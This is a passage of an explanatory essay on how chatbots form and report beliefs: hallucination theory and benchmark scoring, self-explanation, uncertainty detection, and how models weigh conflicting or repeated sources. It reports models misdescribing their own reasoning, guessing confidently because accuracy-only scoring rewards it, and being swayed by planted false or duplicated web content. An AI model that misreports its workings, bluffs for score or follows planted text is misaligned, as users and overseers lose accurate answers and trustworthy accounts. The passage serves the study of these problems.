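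There is also some evidence that models don't give way blindly. When Pal and colleagues challenged models' answers, the models generally stuck more often with the answers they were more confident in. A tendency to please the user would not by itself explain this pattern.

Even without pressure from the user, a chatbot's answers sometimes fall short of what it has learned. Calderon and colleagues found that a model may have stored a fact that it can't recall. If such a model replies that it doesn't know who someone's mother was, the reply fairly reflects what it can recall, even though the answer is stored in its weights. The reply isn't a lie, just as a person isn't lying when she says she can't remember a name that is on the tip of her tongue.

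### Describing its own workings

Researchers can sometimes check a chatbot's explanation of how it reached an answer. Anthropic's team examined the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One path estimated the approximate total while another worked out the last digit exactly, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model instead described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1.

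The model gave the right answer and a wrong explanation of how it got there, but there is no sign that it was hiding anything. Training adjusted its weights until its sums came out right, and it learned to explain addition from text in which people describe how they add. Neither process required it to have information about its own method. This is one sum in one small model, but it shows that a fluent explanation can be unconnected with what the network did.

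A model's reports of what it believes may be more trustworthy than its reports of how it reached an answer. In Smolin and Wilder's experiment, the probabilities that capable models stated were a good guide to their other answers. The difference makes sense because a model can report a belief without examining itself. Someone asked whether she believes it will rain usually answers by thinking about the weather, not about her own mind. A model asked how likely a patient is to have kidney disease can likewise answer by assessing the patient, but to say how it added two numbers, it would have to know something about its own activations.

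An explanation that a model writes after its answer can't have affected that answer. Reasoning that it writes first is in the context window when it produces the answer, so it can affect it, as it did in Smolin and Wilder's experiment, though it may still leave out something that influenced the result. A user who wants to know why a chatbot recommends one drug over another will learn more by asking it to compare them before it recommends one than by asking for its reasons afterwards, but neither account is a record of what happened inside the network.

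## Why do chatbots state falsehoods with confidence?

Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a fluent but wrong account of how it had added two numbers, and chatbots make similar mistakes about the world. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in the autumn.

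Made-up birthdays like these are hallucinations, or plausible falsehoods presented as fact, but chatbots can also be wrong in other ways. A chatbot that names a company's former director as the current one may be repeating something that was true when its training data ended. Another may copy a human error or a joke. In February 2025, Google's AI Overview cited as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, counts this as a hallucination, but a person had made up the story, and the system's mistake was treating it as reliable. A chatbot can also misread a text the user supplied, for instance by summarizing a report and adding a resignation that the report doesn't mention.

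These errors have different remedies. Developers can correct outdated answers with newer data and copied errors with cleaner data, and a program can check a summary against the original text. Because such a check is possible, Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, see no clear statistical argument that a model must make errors about a text it is given. But none of these remedies would help a model state a person's birthday if nobody has written it down. Many researchers use "hallucination" for all these errors. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), for example, applies it to any fluent output that is incorrect, unsupported or unfaithful to its context. Two published hallucination rates may therefore measure quite different kinds of error.

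### Birthdays that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala argue that a model can hallucinate even if everything in its training text is true. Their argument depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance of rain. Roughly, a language model is calibrated in their sense if it makes statements of a given kind about as often as they occur in ordinary text.

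A training text might mention birthdays 1,000 times, giving those of 80 famous people ten times each and those of 200 other people once each. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses the single mentions to estimate how much the text leaves out. If we remove one of the 1,000 mentions at random, there is a 20% chance that it was the only one for that person. So if we collected more text from the same sources, about 20% of its birthday mentions should be for people whose birthdays are missing from the training text.

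A calibrated model reproduces this pattern, so about 20% of the birthdays it writes are new ones. It can't work out the dates, and a random date is right only once in 365 times, so nearly 20% of its birthday statements will be false. The false statements may be about people other than the 200 whom the text mentions once, since the model may have learned those dates. The 200 are used to estimate how many other people are missing. In practice a network may need several mentions to learn a fact, as the experiments with invented biographies showed, so a real model could do worse.

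Kalai and colleagues' 2025 paper gives a version of this result for a model that answers questions. With probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them whose answer appears only once, E is the number of possible wrong answers to each question, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. For birthdays, E is 364. With 100 million examples and s at 20%, the second and third terms subtract about two percentage points, so a perfectly calibrated model would be wrong at least 18% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can keep its error rate close to s, so the lowest achievable error rate can't be much higher than this estimate.

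The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each fact has one standard wording, and that the correct answers are random and unrelated. These assumptions fit birthdays well, and also what people had for lunch. If half of all posts about lunch report something that appears nowhere else, Kalai and Vempala would expect about half of a calibrated model's lunch reports to be false. The proof doesn't apply to arithmetic, because a model can learn the rules, or to facts that appear many times, such as the titles of published articles. Invented references therefore need some other explanation, such as a network's limited capacity.

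### Recognising a valid statement

The 2025 paper also explains errors about things that do follow a pattern. Kalai and colleagues compare writing text with a yes-or-no test called Is-It-Valid. Half of the statements in the test are valid ones drawn from the training distribution, and half are errors chosen at random. Any language model can take this test if we count it as accepting each statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They prove that

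err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model writes an error, err_iiv is the model's error rate on the test, and |V| is the number of valid statements. δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the total probability of those statements in the training distribution. The formula requires a training distribution without errors and a finite set of plausible statements, each either valid or not. It doesn't depend on the network's design or on whether the model predicts one word at a time.

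A single missing birthday shows how the formula works. There are 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know". Let's say that ordinary text always gives the date, while the model, which has never read it, gives each of the 365 dates an equal chance. Since 1/365 is just below 1/364, the model rejects every date, including the right one. It therefore gets all the errors in the test right and all the valid statements wrong, which makes err_iiv one half. It accepts nothing, so δ is zero. The formula gives

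err ≥ 2 × 1/2 − 2/364 − 0 ≈ 0.995

and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or about 0.997.

A model that always answered "I don't know" would never be wrong. It would give a probability of 1 to a reply that ordinary text, in this example, never contains, so δ would equal 1 and the formula would allow an error rate of zero. But pretraining should bring δ close to zero, because if a model gives the statements it accepts too much or too little probability overall, rescaling those probabilities would reduce its prediction error. Consistent with this, OpenAI's own test of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions found that the pretrained model was well calibrated and that post-training made its calibration worse.

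Some errors come from a poor model rather than missing information. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The network receives the word as a few tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

This account also helps explain why the false statements sound confident. People who write down a birthday rarely add that they are guessing. Kalai and Vempala note that a model seldom breaks off with "actually never mind, I have no idea", because such remarks are rare in its training text. A pretrained model can therefore give a date a probability of 1/365 and still write it in the words people use for dates they know.

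### What a guess is worth

Post-training is supposed to correct this by teaching the model to admit when it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues think that the usual way of scoring models works against it. If a model is 60% confident in an answer, and a correct answer earns one point while an error costs nothing, a guess earns 0.6 points on average. "I don't know" earns nothing. If an error costs three points, the guess earns

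0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6

and the model does better to decline. When an error costs L points, guessing pays only if the model's confidence is above L/(1 + L). This threshold is 50% for a penalty of one point, 75% for three and 90% for nine. With no penalty, any guess is worth making.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks in 2025 and found that nine marked answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". This kind of grading can hide large differences in error rates. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered almost every question and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made many fewer errors.

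In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tested a remedy on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice, compared its answers and declined to respond if they conflicted. This reduced errors in all four models but also reduced accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. The team then stated the scoring rule in each question, with rewards for declining equivalent to penalties of one, three and nine points for a wrong answer. Under these rules, the remedy improved every model's score.

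The experiment shows that a scoring rule can change which version of a model looks better. It doesn't show how much hallucination the usual rules have caused, because the team didn't train any models under different rules. Companies are also free to reward different things in training than public benchmarks do. Stating the rule wasn't enough to stop the models from guessing. They declined to answer more often as the penalty rose, but without the remedy, all four scored below zero at penalties of three and nine points, which is worse than if they had never answered.

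Human ratings may add to the problem. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate several chatbots over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and accepted well-written errors as credible. The study didn't involve training, but a model trained on ratings like these could learn that a firm, polished answer scores higher than an honest "I'm not sure".

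### Familiar names

To decline at the right moments, a model needs some internal sign that it lacks the answer. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for one using sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's activations down into simpler patterns. They found directions in activation space that indicate whether the model recognises a name, such as an athlete's or a film's. They had trained the autoencoders on a base model, yet changing the activations along these directions also changed whether the chat version refused to answer. Post-training seems to have used a signal that pretraining had already produced. Changing the activations this way also disrupted the attention that normally carries facts about a name to the end of the question, where the model starts its answer.

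Lindsey and colleagues found a related circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that makes the model decline to answer by default. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates features for things the model knows, and these features suppress the refusal. The circuit can fail when the model recognizes a name but lacks the fact the user wants. For instance, the name of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy can be familiar enough to suppress the refusal even when the model can't answer the question about him.

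This would make obscure questions about well-known people especially risky, and questions about completely unfamiliar names safer. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested the prediction about unfamiliar names by asking 57 models about 200 invented bacterial species. The prompt allowed them to answer "NA" for unfamiliar species. They did so 66% of the time, but assigned the invented species to a group in 33.6% of cases. GPT-5-nano answered "NA" 99.5% of the time and Llama 3.2 3B only 8%. The best models can therefore reliably decline when a name is unfamiliar, although a program that always answered "NA" would have got a perfect score on this test.

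The internal state behind "I don't know" also responds to things other than whether the model knows the answer. A research update in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread reports that this state became more active when the model played a child, even though the model knew the answer. A refusal can therefore be as misleading about what a model has learned as an answer can.

### Asking the same question again

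Users of a commercial chatbot can't inspect its activations, but they can ask it the same question several times. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this idea into a measurement. A program collects several answers to one question, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates

H = −Σ p(k) × ln p(k)

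where p(k) is the share of answers in group k. H is zero if all the answers agree, and it rises as they spread over more groups. The table shows five answers to questions about two invented people.

| Attempt | Where did Clara Venn grow up? | Where did Tom Arkell grow up? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leeds | Leeds |
| 2 | She grew up in Leeds. | He grew up in York. |
| 3 | In Leeds, Yorkshire | In Hull |
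| 4 | Leeds was her childhood home. | York was his childhood home. |
| 5 | The city of Leeds | The city of Leeds |
| Semantic entropy | 0 | 1.05 |

A measure based only on wording would count all five answers in each column as different and give both questions the same value, 1.61. Grouping by meaning shows that the model has a consistent answer about Clara and none about Tom. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, semantic entropy consistently detected errors better than measures based on the probabilities of individual tokens. A system can also use semantic entropy to decide which questions to answer, which raises its accuracy on those questions.

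Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. It would probably have caught DeepSeek-V3's three birthdays. It can't catch an error that the model repeats every time, such as a popular myth or the cake temperature that Slocum and colleagues trained into their models. The five answers about Clara would have zero entropy even if they were all wrong.

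Asking a model the same question several times can help show whether a false answer reflects a false belief. If the model gives a different date each time it is asked for a person's birthday, it probably has no settled view, even though it states each date as fact. It is more likely to have a false belief if it gives the same wrong date when the question is worded in many different ways.

### How often current models are wrong

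The company Artificial Analysis runs a test called *AA-Omniscience* that separates wrong answers from refusals. It asks 6,000 specialist questions in six areas, including law, health and software engineering, which models must answer from memory. The main score, on a scale from −100 to 100, adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives zero for refusals. When the test launched in November 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 4.8. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43.

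Fable 5.1 answered 67% of the questions correctly and scored 43, so it must have got about 24% wrong. The other 9% were refusals or partly correct answers. The same calculation works for GPT-5.5, which had the highest accuracy on an earlier version of the leaderboard.

| System | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly correct | Wrong, as a share of all replies that weren't correct | Wrong, as a share of answers that were clearly right or wrong |
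|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% | 26% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 39% |
| A program that always declines | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | none to count |

When Fable 5.1 fails to give the correct answer, it gives a wrong one about 73% of the time and seldom declines. Artificial Analysis calls this figure, shown in the fifth column, the hallucination rate. It is not the share of the model's answers that are false. For deciding whether to trust an answer, the relevant figure is the one in the last column, about 26%, but it applies only to hard questions answered from memory and isn't an estimate for everyday use.

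MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, has the lowest hallucination rate on the leaderboard, at 1%. A model can easily achieve a low rate by declining most of the questions it can't answer, and the rate doesn't measure how many it can answer. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 have improved on the main score partly by answering more questions correctly. Fable 5.1 also gives fewer wrong answers than GPT-5.5, but both still guess on most of the questions they can't answer correctly.

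### Is hallucination inevitable?

Shao calls hallucinations "structurally inevitable" and expects them to persist as long as models work by predicting the next token. Kalai and colleagues reply that they are inevitable only for base models. Developers could easily build a system that never hallucinates by having it answer a fixed list of questions from a database, do sums with a calculator and say "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, also argues that hallucinations are not inevitable for chatbots, because they can decline to answer when they are uncertain.

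The database shows that hallucination isn't logically necessary, but nobody would use it as a chatbot, because people want chatbots to say things that aren't in a database. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that the risk comes from saying such things. Using Kalai and Vempala's framework, they ask whether a model could avoid hallucinating by being badly calibrated. They find that a model that gives any probability to statements outside its training data will hallucinate with high probability, however well or badly it is calibrated. More training data alone won't eliminate the problem as long as the model still gives such statements some probability.

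The proof assumes that true statements are rare and that all statements a model hasn't read are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for strangers' birthdays but not for sums or conclusions that follow from known facts. A model can correctly add two numbers that nobody has added before. So the result shows only that a chatbot will hallucinate when it has no way of telling which new statements are true, not that it must do so whenever it says something new.

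In those cases the chatbot should decline, though doing so can also withhold right answers. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) points out that a system can always avoid hallucination by declining everything, so what matters is how many questions it can safely answer. Suppose a well-calibrated model is asked 100 questions, and is 96% confident in its answers to 50 of them, 60% confident in 30 and 20% confident in the other 20. If it answers them all, it will on average get 70 right and 30 wrong. If it declines whenever its confidence is below 75%, it will on average get 48 right and 2 wrong, and leave 50 unanswered. Declining those 50 gives up 22 right answers to avoid 28 wrong ones, and the model would have to decline the other 50 as well to be certain of avoiding the remaining errors.

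Making a model decline more questions loses many more right answers for each error avoided if its confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, steering Gemma 3 27B from high to low confidence works out at about 150 fewer right answers and about 147 fewer errors over 500 questions. Steering is a crude way to make a model decline, and more refined methods should do better. But these figures show that a model can become more cautious without getting better at distinguishing questions it can answer correctly from those it can't.

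Web search can supply some missing answers, but Kalai and colleagues note that a model must still respond in some way when the search finds nothing. OpenAI adds that some questions have no answer that anyone could find, so a model that never declines to answer will always make some errors. How cautious a model should be depends on the use. Kalai and colleagues contrast an invented meaning for an acronym with a false claim about how much weight a lift can carry. A 60% chance of being right may be good enough for the acronym, but not for the lift's weight limit.

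## How do models judge which sources to trust?

A chatbot that searches the web may find a page that contradicts what it learned in training, or two pages that contradict each other. In 2024 Google's search summaries included advice to eat rocks and put glue on pizza, probably because the system had retrieved jokes or mistakes. To avoid such errors, a model needs a way to rely more on better sources. It might learn to do this during training, when text from good and bad sources shapes the same weights, or do it later, when it has documents in its context window.

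### Learning which sources to learn from

Pretraining measures prediction error the same way for a medical textbook and a conspiracy forum. But the textbook is more useful for predicting other text, so a model might come to absorb more from it. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) tested this idea on Pythia 2.8B, a small open model.

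In one experiment, researchers replaced the names of famous people with random strings, so that Cleopatra might become "xyz", and trained a model on questions and answers about xyz. They also trained it on definitions such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is a tag that represents a source. One tag always introduced correct definitions and another always false ones. Because both tags were meaningless strings, the model could learn which to rely on only by comparing the definitions with the answers.

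The team then trained the model on definitions of new strings, without any questions. These definitions were all correct, whichever tag they had. The model still answered questions about the new people better when their definitions had the reliable tag. The difference was small, but it was consistent over 20 repetitions and also appeared in other models.

A possible explanation involves gradients. The gradient g for a piece of text lists how the model's error on that text would change if each weight changed slightly. The team compared the gradients for a definition and for a question about the same person:

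similarity = (g_definition · g_question) / (|g_definition| × |g_question|)

When the similarity is positive, learning the definition also tends to improve the answer. After the first round of training, the similarity was higher for new definitions with the reliable tag, even before the model had trained on them. The team doesn't know exactly what causes this difference.

A source's reputation could even outweigh the evidence. When the team made the good tag right 95% of the time, the model relied more on that tag's few false definitions than on the bad tag's few correct ones. The team couldn't use probes to tell from the model's activations which tag had introduced a person, at least with the usual word order. The model may therefore learn more from a good source without keeping a record of which information came from it.

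In a related result, Allen-Zhu and Li later found that putting a fixed string before useful training documents helped a model answer questions about them. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets results like Krasheninnikov's as a kind of inference, in which the model concludes that a source is reliable because that would explain the rest of its training data. But these experiments use artificial data, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues say researchers still need to reproduce the effect with the kind of text that real models learn from. They also warn that a conspiracy theory could look reliable if enough other text supported it. Their model learned which tag agreed with the answers, and would have done so even if the answers had been false.

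### When a document contradicts memory

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested six models on 1,294 questions about subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and recent news. Each model answered once from memory and once with a document that contained the answer. The researchers also created up to ten false versions of each document, with errors ranging from slight to absurd.

| Model | Followed a false document when its own answer was right | Followed a true document when its own answer was wrong |
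|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40% | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 49% | 86% |
| Llama 3 | 53% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 84% |

A sound method can sometimes lead a model to give up a correct answer. Suppose a model's memory is right 70% of the time, documents are right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. Over 100 questions, a model that always followed the document would lose about 7 correct answers and gain about 27, compared with relying on memory alone. *ClashEval* makes always following the document look worse than it would in ordinary use, because most of its documents are false. Still, Claude Opus followed true documents as often as GPT-4o did and false ones only half as often, so GPT-4o could have done better.

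The models were less likely to follow a document the further its figure was from their own, and the more confident they were in their first answer. For example, GPT-4o first gave 20 mg as the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, when the correct figure was 30 mg. It switched to 30 mg when the document contained that figure, and to 45 mg when a false version contained that instead, but it rejected 300 mg. Judging a document by plausibility therefore protects better against absurd errors than subtle ones, which a patient or doctor is also less likely to notice.

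Telling a model how reliable a source is doesn't always help. Suppose a source recommends one of four options, is right with probability r, and spreads its errors evenly over the other three. Its advice should multiply the odds of the recommended option, compared with any one of the others, by

3r / (1 − r)

This is 7 for a source that is right 70% of the time and 1 for a source that guesses, whose advice should change nothing. It is 0 for a source that is never right, so the model should rule out the option that source recommends. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) tested a Gemma and a Qwen model on 200 multiple-choice items each. Both moved substantially towards the recommended answer even when the prompt described the source as right 25% or 0% of the time. They also moved further for a source described as 1% reliable than for one described as 5% reliable. Mentioning an answer in the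 prompt seems to make it more likely, whatever the prompt says about its source.

### What makes a page convincing

When two pages disagree on a question a model can't settle from memory, the model has to judge which page to trust. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected real web pages on disputed questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They showed a model one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no", and recorded which side it took. A paragraph's win rate is the share of opposing paragraphs it beats.

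For most of the models, the best predictor of a paragraph's win rate was how closely it matched the question. Adding a line saying the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially. Rewriting a paragraph in a more neutral tone or adding scientific references made little difference or lowered it. The researchers conclude that models overlook signs of credibility that matter to people.

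That conclusion needs some care because Claude Instant wrote the new versions, and a reference that a language model adds to a finished paragraph doesn't make its claims better supported. Ignoring such a reference could be sensible, but a line announcing the topic did sway the models, though it doesn't add support either. The researchers also left out the web addresses, so the experiment shows how models from 2023 judged text without the source names that readers would normally use.

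### Well-known names and repeated claims

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an outlet's name affects how models judge a news story. The researchers gave 12 models pairs of stories with the same content but different outlets' names, and asked which story met higher journalistic standards. Several models strongly preferred certain outlets, and these models tended to favour the same ones. Telling the models to disregard the source mostly didn't work.

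When the stories are identical, only the outlet's name could justify a choice, so a preference isn't necessarily a bias. Some of the preferences were sensible. In a similar test with research papers, models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for papers on health but only 19% of the time for papers on computer vision. Other preferences made less sense. Models treated an outlet differently depending on whether they were given its age or the equivalent founding year. GPT-4.1 Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name but 53% of the time under its X handle, @apfactcheck.

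Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, avoided real reputations by inventing both the facts and the sources. They showed 13 open models two tables that disagreed about a fictional person, building or event, and measured how much naming the sources changed the probability of an answer:

source preference = Pr(A | sources named) − Pr(A | no sources named)

Most of the models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and both to private individuals and social media users. They also preferred newspapers with more readers and accounts with more followers.

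This order reversed when a social media account's table appeared twice. Every model then favoured it over the government's, and the average preference shifted by about 30 percentage points. The shift was 34 points when two different accounts had a table each. But when the researchers put both accounts' names above a single table, the shift was only 6 points, and the models still favoured the government. The models were therefore responding mainly to how often the text appeared, even though a second copy adds no evidence.

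These two studies suggest that models are highly sensitive to sources, but *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) found almost no such sensitivity. The researchers asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as what percentage of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973. They then told the model that a particular news site had given another figure, and asked the question again. The figure was the true answer multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3. The 132 sites varied in popularity and in how reliable experts considered them.

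When the researchers compared two sites making the same claim, the more reliable site produced the larger change in the model's answer only 51% or 52% of the time. Across all trials, the size of the change correlated at 0.03 with a site's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. Newer and larger models were better at resisting false claims. GPT-5 kept a correct answer 92% of the time, compared with 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it was no better at distinguishing reliable sites from unreliable ones.

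The difference probably comes from what information the models had besides the source. In the other two experiments, the competing stories or tables were equally plausible, so the models could use the source to choose between them. Here the model already had its own answer, and the reliable sites were wrong as often as the unreliable ones. A model that knows the right figure should reject a false one whether it comes from a respected newspaper or a fringe site. This can't explain all the results, because the models often started with a wrong answer, and in those cases a site's reliability should have mattered.

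### Rating a source and using the rating

A model might fail to distinguish between news sites because it doesn't know which ones are reliable, or because it knows but doesn't apply the knowledge. To separate these possibilities, Ashkinaze and colleagues had models rate each site before reconsidering their answers. The models' ratings correlated with the experts' ratings at 0.41, so the models had some knowledge of the sites. The changes in their answers correlated with their own ratings at 0.46, much higher than in the ordinary trials. Asking for a rating first helps, but it corrects only part of the problem.

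In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru and colleagues (2025) compared six models' ratings of news sites with those of two expert organisations, NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check, and with the judgments of non-experts. The models' verdicts often matched the experts', but the researchers argue that the models reached them differently, by associating certain words with credible or unreliable outlets. A summary from their own university, Sapienza's *The illusion of judgement in Large Language Models*, describes the models as picking out keywords and frequent signals. The researchers call the danger "epistemia", an illusion of knowledge that arises when plausible wording replaces checking.

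It is easier to show that models agree with experts than to explain why. In an exercise described in Scientific American, researchers had models state the criteria they were using to judge news headlines, but such statements may not describe what the network did, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it adds numbers showed. Models may also have read the experts' ratings, or many articles that repeat them, during training. A model that had learned an outlet's reputation this way would agree with the experts without assessing the outlet itself, much as a person might call a newspaper reliable because everyone she knows does.

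A model's credibility ratings don't always predict which sources it will favour. Schuster and colleagues found that in 38 of 195 comparisons, a model rated one kind of source more credible when asked directly, but favoured the other kind when the two disagreed about a fact. A company that wants to know how its chatbot treats sources should therefore give it conflicting documents as well as asking it to rate them.

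### What a citation can show

Many chatbots now link to the pages behind their answers, so users can check whether a page supports a claim. But a page can support a claim and still be a bad source, as with the April Fool's story about microscopic bees. *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2025) argues that a review of many studies supports a medical claim much more strongly than a government press release does, even if the chatbot reports both accurately.

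A list of citations may also leave out a source that influenced the answer. *The SMeL Test* (2025) gave models two sources, such as *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and Reddit, and told them to ignore the unreliable one when writing a summary. The unreliable source still influenced between 57% and 87% of the summaries by GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3, as graded by another language model. A user who saw only a link to *Britannica* would have no reason to suspect that Reddit had influenced the summary.

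Grokipedia shows how citations can change when a model writes a whole reference work. Elon Musk launched it in October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia, with articles written by the chatbot Grok. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) compares 883,858 Grokipedia articles, nearly all of them, with the Wikipedia articles of the same names.

| Measure | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
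| Citations to sources that Wikipedia's editors call generally reliable | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to sources they call generally unreliable | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Articles citing at least one source they have blacklisted | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| Citations to sites scoring 0.6 or more out of 1 in independent ratings | 27.4% | 21.3% |

The first three rows judge Grokipedia by the standards of its rival, Wikipedia, and Triedman works part-time for a branch of the Wikimedia organisation. The independent ratings are therefore important, and they show the same pattern. The third row exaggerates the difference, because Grokipedia's articles are longer and cite about twice as many sources, so each article is more likely to include a bad one. The worst sources are a tiny share of the total. For example, Grokipedia has 42 citations to the neo-Nazi site Stormfront, while Wikipedia has none.

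By contrast, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found that 72 of Wikipedia's most-edited articles averaged 493 citations on Wikipedia and 321 on Grokipedia. Both findings can be right, since thousands of edits have given these articles far more references than an ordinary Wikipedia page has. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also found that Grokipedia cited less scholarly work in these articles and more material from ordinary users and civic organisations.

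These counts don't show how Grok would choose sources on its own. xAI, the company that makes it, decides what instructions it gets, and different instructions could produce a different encyclopedia. Eric Berg raises a similar concern in *From Grok to Grokipedia* (SERRC, November 2025), a reply to Schneider. He discusses how propagandists use chatbots to shape how people see the world, a subject Schneider mentioned only briefly. The citation counts can't show that anyone at xAI intended to produce propaganda, but they do show that one company can change the sources behind hundreds of thousands of articles at once, without the public arguments that Wikipedia's editors have over individual sources.

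### Text written for models, and by them

People can influence a chatbot's answers without owning it, by publishing material for it to find. The experiments above suggest that they may not need good evidence, because a model can give more weight to a page that closely matches the question or to a false claim that appears many times. Khan and colleagues warn that an impostor could also exploit a model's preference for a respected outlet by using a similar name.

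Developers can restrict searches to sources they have vetted, as Wan and colleagues suggest, but someone must then decide which sources qualify. Removing duplicates is difficult because copies on the web often differ in wording, and independent sources may use the same words. Schuster and colleagues instead trained one small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79%, but they tested it only on their own artificial tables.

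Copying is harder to detect when language models write the text. Grokipedia's article on the Mejia Thermal Power Station in India has the same opening sentences as Wikipedia's, including the error "Commissioned on 1996". The article doesn't credit Wikipedia, and only about one in 100,000 of Grokipedia's citations links to a site run by Wikipedia's parent foundation. A chatbot that retrieved both articles would find two encyclopedias in agreement, even though one had copied from the other. If the chatbot's answer then appeared on a third website, a later model could count it as further support.

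### Checking sources against other sources

Suppose a model learns from two groups of websites. The sites in each group agree with one another and call the other group unreliable. If the model judged a site by how well it fitted the rest of the training text, it would rate whichever group had written more as more reliable, and nothing in the text could show that the smaller group was right. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model had the same limitation, because it could not check the answers that taught it which tag to rely on.

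A person can sometimes check a claim without relying on other text. If websites disagree about whether the bridge in her town has closed, she can go and look. After several checks like this, she will have some idea of which sites are right more often. A chatbot can do something similar in a few areas, for instance by running a program to test a calculation. On most other subjects, a web search only gives it more text to compare.

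Yet people can't check most of what they believe this way. Few patients have tested whether the dose of a drug is right, and a reader who wonders whether a newspaper is reliable will usually consult other publications. People are also vulnerable to repetition. Schuster and colleagues cite psychological research in which people rated a claim as more accurate if they had seen it once before, sometimes even when its source wasn't credible. People who have forgotten where they heard a claim can't reconsider it when they learn that the source was bad.

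People can also check a few claims directly, but this helps them judge reports of distant events only if a source's reliability on one subject carries over to another. A local paper that is always right about bridges may be unreliable about vaccines. Models can make some use of a source's record too. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) cites work in which models adjusted their trust in other agents based on past exchanges. But a record is only as reliable as the method used to check the source's earlier claims, and if those claims were checked against other sources, the model is still relying on those sources.

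## How does a chatbot decide what is relevant?

Before a chatbot can judge whether a source is reliable, it has to find one that bears on the question. Someone who asks why the bridge on Mill Lane is closed may need one inspection report out of billions of web pages. Relevance determination means selecting, from everything available, what bears on the question. This problem worried philosophers long before chatbots, and Jerry Fodor argued that computation, as he understood it, probably couldn't explain how people solve it.

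### The frame problem

The worry grew out of a technical problem that the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. Suppose a robot has one rule for how painting changes an object's colour and another for how moving changes its position. It paints a red chair blue and then moves it into the garden. We would conclude that the chair in the garden is blue, but the robot can't, because its rules don't rule out that moving a chair also changes its colour. Its programmer has to add a rule that moving leaves colour unchanged, another that painting leaves position unchanged, and so on. With 100 kinds of action and 1,000 properties, the robot could need nearly 100,000 rules for what actions leave unchanged.

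This was the original frame problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, logicians have more or less solved it by finding ways to state the general default that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence otherwise.

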